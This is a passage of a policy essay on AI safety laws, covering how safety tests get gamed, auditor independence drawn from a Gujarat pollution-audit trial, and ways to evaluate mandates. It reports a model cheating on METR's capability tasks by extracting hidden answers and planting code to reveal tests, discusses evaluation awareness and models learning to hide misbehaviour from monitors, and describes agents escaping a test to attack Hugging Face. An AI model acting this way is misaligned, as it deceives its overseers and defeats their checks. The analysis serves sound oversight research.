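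The models in the study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now far behind the leading ones. In 2025, Ren and others from the same group built a benchmark called MASK, which separates honesty from knowledge by comparing a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Larger models scored higher on knowledge but not on honesty. That suggests researchers can design safety tests that don't simply reward capability, although they have to check each one. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would pass that check, and recommended that designers of new safety benchmarks publish how closely scores correlate with capability. A regulator could require the same figure before writing a test into a rule.

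### When the model cheats

In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a model itself can game a test. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, wanted to estimate the model's "50% time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete half the time.

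METR (2026) detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic software. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. On another it hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal what the final tests contained. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
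|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, partly because it had too few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

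No law depended on this test of ability, but the same uncertainty could decide a legal case. Suppose a statute required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt if cheating counted as failure, but not under either of the other scoring methods. A legislature could specify the scoring method in advance, but it would find it harder to control how much a model cheats, which METR thinks may also depend on how the tester words the instructions.

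Cheating on METR's tasks would make the model look more capable than it was, but cheating on a test of safeguards would make it look safer, which is the more dangerous error. A model that can tell when it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, might behave well only during the test, much as Volkswagen's cars did.

A mandate could make bad behaviour harder to detect. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. It was open about this partly because OpenAI had not trained it to make its written reasoning look better. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to hide it. A law that penalized each detected instance of cheating would push developers to reduce detections, and training a model not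 to cheat visibly may be easier than training it not to cheat at all.

### Promises that developers write themselves

The state laws that bind developers to their own safety frameworks in effect let each developer choose its pass mark, which rewards modest promises. Suppose a company isn't sure how its next model will behave. It thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of breaching a promise to keep dangerous answers below 2 per cent of test attempts, but a 1 per cent chance if it promises 5 per cent. With a fine of $1 million, the stricter promise has an expected cost of $300,000 and the looser one $10,000, for the same model. Bad publicity from a breach would add to the difference.

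This form of goal displacement is less harmful at first than a badly designed test. In the earlier example, a developer with a score of 8 could set its own pass mark at 8, and its model's safety would stay at 24. Before these laws, developers could easily make ambitious public commitments, which put some pressure on rivals to match them. If lawyers now remove every number from the next version of a commitment, outsiders will later have less to hold the company to.

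A company can withdraw a demanding promise, as Anthropic did when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version no longer requires a pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, and it relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

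Anthropic's main stated reason was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also pointed out that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that a company would struggle to meet some of the strictest requirements alone.

The policy was voluntary, and Anthropic had already published a separate framework to comply with SB 53, so fear of a Californian fine probably doesn't explain the change. SB 53 would also have allowed Anthropic to make the same change to its binding framework, as long as it published its reasons. But the separate documents show another way companies can respond to such laws. They can keep ambitious goals in a voluntary document and put only promises they are sure they can keep in the binding one.

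That duty to explain has some value, because critics can compare the versions and dispute the reasons. A common minimum standard would do more, because it would stop a company from setting its own pass mark. It would also answer Anthropic's argument about competition, since Anthropic's rivals would have to meet the same standard.

### Making a test harder to game

The most direct way to counter goal displacement is to make test preparation less useful. Suppose the regulator in the earlier example writes four versions of its test and chooses one at random on the day. A developer that spreads a unit of preparation across all four adds only 0.5 to its score on the one chosen, instead of 2. General work is then the way to pass that takes the least effort, and safety rises to 36.

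A developer might still gamble by putting 4 units into general work and 4 into preparing for one version, which would give it a one-in-four chance of passing with a safety level of only 12. If the surcharge is small, that gamble might be worthwhile, so random tests need a serious penalty for failure.

Secret tests are a particular problem for technology forcing, because firms need to know years in advance what they have to achieve. The regulator can mostly solve this by publishing the dangers it will test for, the pass mark and some sample questions, while keeping the actual questions secret, as examination boards do. It would also have to replace the questions regularly. Testing a model through the developer's own servers reveals the questions to the developer, unless the contract or the technical setup prevents it.

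After the Volkswagen scandal, regulators made car tests less predictable. In September 2015 the EPA warned carmakers that it might test cars under driving conditions it had not announced, and in 2017 the European Union began requiring emissions tests on real roads. Road tests vary with traffic and weather, so they lose some of the repeatability that courts favor. AI regulators would face a similar choice between a fixed set of questions and skilled testers who improvise.

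Using several tests at once helps for a different reason. Suppose the developer has to score 12 on each of three tests, and preparing for one doesn't help with the others. If the developer moves 3 units of effort from general work to preparation, one for each test, every score loses 3 points and gains back only 2. Preparation is then a waste of effort, even though each individual test is as easy to prepare for as before.

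This protection fails if one trick works on every test. A model that could recognize testing in general would pass all three, and three benchmarks whose scores all rose with capability would provide little more information than one. A regulator would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a secret test, records of the model's behavior in ordinary use, and an inspection of the developer's safeguards by someone the developer didn't choose.

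Even a flawed test may be better than none. Suppose a developer needs a score of 12 to pass, and preparation adds 2 points per unit but no more than 6 points in total, so the other 6 must come from general work. The careful developer from the earlier example did 8 units of general work before the mandate, and a careless rival did 2. If both now pass with as little work as possible, each does 6 units of general work. The safety level of the careful developer's model falls from 24 to 18, while that of the rival's model rises from 6 to 18.

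Whether that is an improvement depends on which company is most likely to cause a catastrophe. If it is the least careful one, the mandate has tripled the safety of the model that matters most. The careful company could avoid its loss by keeping all 8 units of general work and adding 2 units of preparation, which is one unit more than the route with the least work requires. A government could accept such a test as an industry-wide minimum, but it would be a poor way to get the leading developers to invent anything.

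## Does it matter who does the testing?

Who tests an AI model probably matters a good deal, because a tester who needs the developer's next contract has a reason to report favourable results. The best evidence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India, where a new way of choosing and paying auditors cut false reports by about 80 per cent. Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as the Indian factories did before the experiment.

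There are four main ways to arrange the testing:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests itself | Developer | Developer | Complete | Developer, which may publish a summary |
| Developer hires an auditor | Developer | Developer | Whatever the contract or the law provides | Developer first, then others, often with redactions |
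| Regulator assigns an auditor | Regulator, perhaps by lot | All developers, through a common fund | Whatever the law provides | Regulator and developer |
| Public institute tests | Government | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | At present, mostly what developers agree to give | Government, which may keep it secret |

A developer's own staff know the model best and can test it during training without revealing trade secrets to outsiders. California's SB 53 relies mainly on them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. But the testers have a conflict of interest, because they work for the executives who want to release the model.

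A public institute doesn't need developers' money, but it may still need their goodwill. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests new models by agreement with the companies that make them. A government may also want its own country's developers to outcompete foreign rivals, which could make its institute slow to announce bad results.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit. Each factory hires a certified auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. The rules looked strict because an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the state could decertify any auditor who filed false reports.

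*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the third-party audit system hardly worked. A factory could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200, although a proper one at a textile plant cost about $800. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial covering all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants, chosen at random, to hire their own auditors. They assigned each of the other 233 an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of these auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy.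 The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, including 73 per cent just below it. The back-checks found 59 per cent of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance.

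Under the new system that figure fell to about 5 per cent. Better auditors don't seem to explain the improvement, because auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned to.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. But nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and air pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The share of readings within the limit rose only from about 57 to 60 per cent, which could have been chance. The average also depends somewhat on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings,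 the effect fell to about 0.11 standard deviations.

The penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times. Honest auditing therefore gave the worst polluters much more reason to change than it gave the others.

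The trial tested the changes only as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. There is some weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, since reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new system just as the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the whole reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, and warn that the back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the scheme ran longer.

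### What carries over to AI

AI auditors would face a similar conflict of interest, and it may be worse. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms, so most firms could probably survive losing a client. An AI auditor with three frontier developers as clients could lose a third of its income by upsetting one of them.

The back-checks would work less well for AI. They worked for pollution because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same methods. Two honest testers of an AI model can get very different results if, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depends on how they score the model's cheating. If a regulator paid AI auditors to agree with a back-checker, the auditors might copy the back-checker's methods, including its mistakes.

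Less settled tests also weaken deterrence, because a back-check is less likely to prove that a report was false. Suppose a favourable report would win an auditor a $1 million contract renewal, and losing its licence would cost it $10 million. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, and a back-check always exposes a false report, lying has an expected cost of $2 million, so the auditor does better to be honest. If a back-check can prove the report false only a quarter of the time, the expected cost falls to $500,000, which is less than the renewal is worth, and the auditor gains by lying.

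A regulator could avoid some of these problems by rechecking the auditor's facts instead of its judgements. It could keep a copy of the tested model and rerun a fixed set of questions, or compare the auditor's report with the developer's records to see whether the tests took place as described. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable would still be a matter of opinion, so the regulator could have two auditors assess it separately and publish both conclusions.

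Random assignments would also need to last longer than a year, because an auditor takes time to learn how a developer's systems work and annual replacement would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing, and the same reasoning applies here. A fixed term of perhaps three years, which the developer could neither shorten nor renew, would preserve most of the auditor's independence.

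### Audits in Illinois and California

The Illinois General Assembly's text of the law sensibly forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and bans any payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer can still replace an auditor it finds too strict. The law also doesn't provide for back-checks or require developers to change auditors after a set number of years, so in one respect it is looser than Gujarat's old system.

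The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and publication, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test any models, so the developer can still do all the testing itself.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state. Even if officials ask for more, the developer can make the redactions the law permits. This is better than New York City's hiring law, under which several employers paid for audits and then declined to post them, but the state may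 still know less about a problem than the developer and its auditor.

Developers have until 2028 to prepare, and Levi and colleagues suggest that they might run a trial audit first. Illinois could use the time to strengthen the scheme. It can already charge large developers a share of its administrative costs, so the legislature could extend that levy to cover audit fees and let the state choose the auditors. These changes would adopt two of Gujarat's four reforms without creating a new kind of charge.

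California has begun by regulating the auditors. SB 813, one of two bills Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write rules for approving "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an organization, such as for a conflict of interest or a cybersecurity lapse. An approved organization may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result.

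The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell audits of compliance with state law without registering, and members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which sets out successive versions of the bill, shows that legislators weakened its rules on jobs. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final one bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit. An auditor who wants to work for a frontier developer could still audit it leniently and apply for a job soon after the audit ends.

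*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls SB 813 "a first-in-the-nation framework" for outside assessments. But the law states that no company has to hire an approved auditor or undergo an audit to release a model. California will therefore have approved auditors before it requires frontier developers to use them, while Illinois will require outside audits without a state system for approving auditors. Each state needs both the requirement and the approval system, and neither has given its regulator control over which auditor assesses which developer.

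### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer, with access closer to an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The idea is attractive because an outsider who sees only the finished model can't tell how the company uses it internally or which unwelcome test results it left out of its report.

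Outsiders had already done some work of this kind. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR announced a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, also found new weaknesses. It is encouraging that one or two outsiders could find so much in three weeks, but the companies' own staff had missed these weaknesses.

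These visits were short, however, and METR's list of its work up to 5 November includes no long-term placement at either company. The pledges are also voluntary, so a company could end an evaluator's stay at any time. A developer serious about the idea could sign a contract that guarantees access for a fixed period and lets the evaluator publish its conclusions without the developer's approval.

One risk of long placements is that evaluators may come to see things as their hosts do. Duflo and colleagues cite Max Bazerman and others, who argued that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome much of this, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. An evaluator who eats lunch with a developer's staff every day for a year might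 find it harder to say publicly that their model is dangerous.

### Regulatory markets

Some people would go further and let private companies do most of the regulating. In 2019 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that did badly.

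The regulators would compete to find cheaper and more effective ways of checking models, and could pay enough to attract experts. This would apply technology forcing to the tests themselves, which could be valuable when existing tests are so unsettled.

The main objection is that regulators might compete on leniency instead. A developer choosing between a strict regulator and an easy one has good reason to choose the easy one, unless customers or insurers care about the difference. Gujarat's old audit market was much like this. Certified firms competed for clients, which pushed the price below the cost of doing the work. Credit ratings have a similar problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a comparison between a rating agency paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

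The government's power to take away lenient regulators' licences, which supporters can cite as a safeguard, may not be enough. Gujarat's regulator had that power over auditors, but it thought the audits so unreliable that it mostly reviewed them as a formality. Supervision would also be harder for catastrophic risks, because the government would rarely see a failure. Suppose the developers under a strict regulator have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and those under a lenient one have a 1 per cent chance. The chance of a clean record after five years is 99.5 per cent for the strict regulator and 95 per cent for the lenient one. The government would therefore have to inspect the regulators' methods closely, which takes much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to the market.

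SB 813 shares some features with a regulatory market, but legislators removed others. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's sponsor and describes a January version that would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. An earlier text in the California Assembly's *SB 813* defined audits to include assessments against an "advanced safety standard", while the final law's definition covers only a company's controls for complying with state law. The state sets no required level of safety, and developers don't have to take part.

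Under the law, if someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the court can treat an audit that followed a recognized standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That might encourage developers to seek audits, but it also makes a favourable report worth more to them. The agency would need to watch for auditing organizations that never find anything wrong.

### Too few testers

All of these schemes except self-testing need more independent experts than now seem to exist. METR secured funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than the $55 million behind New York's new evaluation centre. The developer in the earlier examples, with $20 billion in annual revenue, takes in $71 million in about 31 hours. A public institute on an ordinary government budget would struggle to match such a company's salaries or computing power.

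The shortage may already be delaying reviews. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in between. METR tested that model before its release, but a detailed review that arrives two or three months late can have little influence on a release decision.

Accounting firms could supply some of the missing staff. Illinois accepts an auditor that has experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier AI safety, so a large accounting firm might qualify by bringing in specialists. These firms know how to check records and internal controls, which is most of what the Illinois audit involves. They would be less able to judge whether a developer's test for biological weapons risks was any good.

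The experts who could judge that tend to move between companies, governments and research groups. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, and a regulator would struggle to work without people who have worked at a frontier developer. But in a field this small, many auditors will know the people they are auditing and may hope to work with them.

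Testers also depend on developers for access. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 blog post, reported that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. Access has improved a good deal. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Illinois could usefully require the same statement from its auditors, since the developer makes the redactions and readers can't judge what is missing.

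Even so, the companies could refuse to take part next time. Apollo Research (2026), which also evaluates models, warns that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify claims about whether developers can keep control of their models. Apollo would benefit from such access, but outside testers can't check what they aren't allowed to see.

Developers have some good reasons to be cautious about giving outside testers access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a tester with access to several developers' unreleased models would be an attractive target. A law that gave testers a right of access would therefore have to set security standards for them, and the cost of meeting those standards could keep out the smaller organizations that governments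 hope will enter the field.

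## How can anyone tell whether a mandate met its aims?

It is fairly easy to check whether developers have published the documents a safety law requires, but very hard to show that the law prevented a catastrophe. No published study seems to have measured whether any frontier AI law made models safer. California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and the debate over its first year is still mostly about whether companies obeyed it. A legislature considering a stricter mandate will have to rely on rough calculations, experience with older rules and whatever evidence it arranges to collect from the start.

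### From compliance to less harm

For a mandate to prevent harm, developers must comply with it, complying must change what they do, the changes must make their models safer, and the safer models must cause less harm than the old ones would have. There is less evidence for each step than for the one before. Anyone can read a published framework, but usually only a developer's staff know whether it changed their plans. Measuring a model's safety takes a test that people trust, and a disaster that didn't happen leaves no record.

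| Step | Possible evidence | Why the next step may still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Frameworks, incident reports, audits | Developers may have written down what they already did |
| Changed behaviour | Safety budgets, delayed releases, new safeguards | The extra work may not make models safer |
| Safer models | The same tests on models from before and after the law | Dangerous users may switch to another model |
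| Less harm | Incidents, deaths, financial losses | (Final step, but harm may have fallen for other reasons) |

A good result at one step doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became far more honest, but the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A study that measured only the auditors' honesty would have made the pollution results look much better than they were. The gap between compliance and change could be even larger under SB 53, because the leading developers had published frameworks before it passed.

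### SB 53's first year

SB 53 produces many documents, but officials can't easily confirm that they are accurate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly objects that the law provides disclosure of intentions, while catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. Private citizens can't sue a developer for breaking the disclosure rules, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so it is up to the attorney general to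 take a disputed case to court.

In one such dispute, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026 (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May OpenAI published the framework that the law requires, in which it promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign a tier from one to three for each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers.

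OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It published assessments of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project objects that this framework doesn't cover loss of control. A court might have to decide whether an assessment under one document can satisfy a promise in the other. The ruling would reveal little about how safe Astra is, because whether OpenAI kept its promises doesn't show whether it improved its safeguards.

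Incident reports are hard to compare over time if the legal definition of an incident changes. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the threshold for reporting as high. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, the harm was to computer systems. The attack might still have qualified under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists a proposal to add loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition, so officials evidently weren't sure it did. If California adds them, reports will probably rise,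 and a careless reader could mistake the increase for a rise in danger.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack. The suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It is unclear from the news coverage whether the suit also relies on SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. His office told reporters that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

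Bonta is suing OpenAI, so he has a reason to portray it as secretive. But if he is even partly right, California had gone more than ten months under a transparency law without learning the full extent of the incidents at one of its largest AI companies.

That criticism is fair because producing evidence is one of SB 53's own aims. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published six days before the lawsuit, presents SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. The law is meant to ease that dilemma by making companies disclose what they know, so that later laws can be better. The report is mainly a guide to implementing such laws, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It regards SB 53 as a critical first step, but concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and get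 enough information about serious incidents.

A reasonable test of SB 53 is whether officials learned anything important that they would not otherwise have known. The public record isn't encouraging, since OpenAI announced the July attack itself and Bonta used a subpoena to investigate it. But developers' summaries of their internal risks are confidential, so officials may have learned more from them than outsiders can see.

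California is moving to change its AI safety law, SB 53, without waiting for an evaluation. In February, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thought it was too soon to judge its effectiveness (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)). By November, a panel of experts had recommended extensive changes, including incident reports within 48 hours instead of 15 days, auditors assigned by the state, and disclosure of how much compute a developer uses to automate its own research (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). OpenAI has also asked for an amendment that would require monitoring of models during training and testing (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

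These may all be sensible responses to the July attack. But if the legislature adopts them together, researchers will struggle to tell which one made a difference.

### Scores for laws on paper

Two research groups published methods for scoring AI policies in 2026, and neither method can show whether a policy works. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a proposal emphasizes five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. A legislator could use the results to see, for example, whether a bill emphasizes export controls more than consumer protection. Carvão and colleagues built their scoring rules from expert advice and computer analysis of policy texts. They disclose the weights so that users can disagree with the weighting, and they say they are not assessing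 effectiveness or desirability.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares seven countries and the European Union. The researchers score each government's whole collection of laws, strategies, funding programmes and guidance, because the best-known law may be a poor guide to the rest. They must cite the provision that supports each score. They also assess whether the responsible institutions could carry out their commitments, which makes the method somewhat more demanding than counting promises. But they evaluate policy only on paper and do not estimate enforcement or outcomes.

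Both methods can give a law a high score before anyone has obeyed it, so neither measures even the first step of the chain. The Stanford analysis, which compared SB 53 with a set of governance principles, found that SB 1047 would have scored higher on several of them. SB 1047 was vetoed, so its higher scores can reflect only what its drafters intended. Such scores are useful for finding gaps in a bill, but they would become less useful if legislators began adding provisions just to raise them.

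### Why quiet years prove little

The most important result is less harm, but this is almost impossible to observe for rare disasters. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year and a mandate halves it. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is high either way, at 95.1 per cent (0.99^5) without the mandate and 97.5 per cent (0.995^5) with it.

Bayes' rule shows how little an official should learn from them. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the mandate halves the risk and that it does nothing. After five quiet years, the probability that it works is:

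0.975 ÷ (0.975 + 0.951) = 0.506

Her confidence should rise from 50 per cent to 50.6. It would take about 436 quiet years to reach 90 per cent.

A catastrophe wouldn't settle the matter either. If at least one happened in the five years, her confidence should fall to about 34 per cent, because a catastrophe can still happen under a mandate that halves the risk. Politicians would probably react more strongly.

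These calculations also assume that the underlying risk stays the same. If more capable models doubled it to 2 per cent a year while the mandate halved it, the actual risk would remain at 1 per cent. The mandate would be preventing half of all catastrophes, but a simple before-and-after comparison would show no effect.

Researchers can learn more from less serious events that happen more often, such as an agent escaping from a test without doing much damage. A fall from 40 such escapes a year to 20 would be hard to explain by chance. But the count depends on how closely developers look. Suppose they notice 20 of 100 escapes a year. If a mandate cuts escapes to 50 but also improves monitoring so that developers notice 40 of them, the number of reports doubles even though there are half as many escapes.

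Fewer small incidents might not mean a lower risk of catastrophe, because a developer could fix the common, harmless failures and miss the rare mechanism that leads to disaster.

### Comparing developers and dates

The middle steps of the chain are easier to study, because researchers can compare developers that a law covers with those it doesn't. It is better to compare only companies close to a legal threshold, because covered companies as a group are richer and have different models, which would make a broader comparison misleading. A developer with $510 million in revenue is probably much like one with $490 million, except that only the first has SB 53's main duties. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, requires each developer's revenue or training compute and the same safety measurement on both sides of the threshold.

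There are too few frontier developers for a comparison of those just above the mandate's threshold with those just below it to work well. Suppose researchers find three of each, and all three covered developers score higher on a safety test than all three exempt ones. That is the best result a study of this size could produce, but it would still happen one time in 20 if the law had no effect and every ranking of the six was equally likely.

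The comparison also fails if companies choose which side of the threshold to be on. A developer that trims a training run to stay under a compute threshold may care less about safety than one that accepts the duties, and a study would then wrongly attribute the difference to the law. Revenue thresholds are harder to avoid because staying below one means giving up sales.

Another approach uses the different dates on which laws take effect. Suppose the share of releases with published outside testing rises from 40 to 70 per cent among developers that a new law covers, and from 35 to 55 per cent among developers it doesn't cover yet. The law's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases:

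(70 − 40) − (55 − 35) = 10 percentage points

Researchers call this method difference-in-differences. It removes any trend that affects both groups equally, such as growing public concern about AI. It needs several years of comparable data from before the law, partly to check that the two groups were following parallel trends.

Researchers would learn little about the laws' effects by comparing states, even though California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the New York and Illinois laws follow a year later. The three states regulate mostly the same companies, and a developer usually sells the same model in all of them. Researchers would do better to compare companies that outgrow SB 53's revenue exemption in different years, though there may be only a handful.

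Studies can also underestimate a mandate's effect if companies respond before it takes effect. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 three months before its start date, and developers could read the bill even earlier. Suppose the law eventually raises a safety score by 30 points, 20 of them between the signing and the start date. A study that measures from the start date will find an effect of only 10 points. Researchers can use an earlier date, but they have to guess when each company began to take the bill seriously.

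Incident and audit records could support more detailed work. To calculate a rate, researchers would need a stable definition of an incident and some measure of how much testing or use the count covers. To see whether stricter frameworks go with fewer failures, they would also need to know which developer had each incident. The public won't get that information under SB 53. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that the state will begin releasing summaries of incident reports in 2027, with identities removed. California could protect companies' secrets and still learn more by letting approved researchers study the full reports under confidentiality rules.

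Audit records will take longer, since California's register of auditors isn't due until 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that registered auditors will have to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and that Newsom has ordered agencies to bring some deadlines in the state's auditing laws forward by about a year. Since audits are voluntary in California, the companies that choose one may be unusually careful, and their records could make audits look more effective than they are. Illinois will avoid this problem by auditing every large developer, but that will leave no unaudited ones for comparison.

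A regulator could get around some of these difficulties by using a lottery, as the Gujarat researchers did, and it could randomize individual models rather than whole companies. If developers released 40 models a year and the regulator had the staff to examine only 20 closely, it could draw those 20 at random and compare how many serious weaknesses outsiders later found in each group. A developer might apply what it learned from one examination to all its models, which would make the examinations look less useful than they were. Even so, a lottery would take little extra effort, because the regulator has to choose which models to examine anyway.

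### How much risk must a rule remove?

A legislature has to decide on a mandate before any of this evidence exists. The usual tool is cost-benefit analysis, which compares a rule's expected costs with the harm it should prevent. For a catastrophic risk, the expected benefit is the size of the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability. Nobody can estimate that reduction with much confidence for AI.

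Break-even analysis turns the calculation round and asks how large the reduction would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost:

required reduction = annual cost ÷ size of the harm

Suppose a mandate costs $500 million a year and would guard against a disaster costing $1 trillion. It breaks even if it cuts the annual probability by 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. That sounds tiny, but whether it is achievable depends on how large the risk was to begin with:

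| Annual risk without the rule | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 50 per cent |
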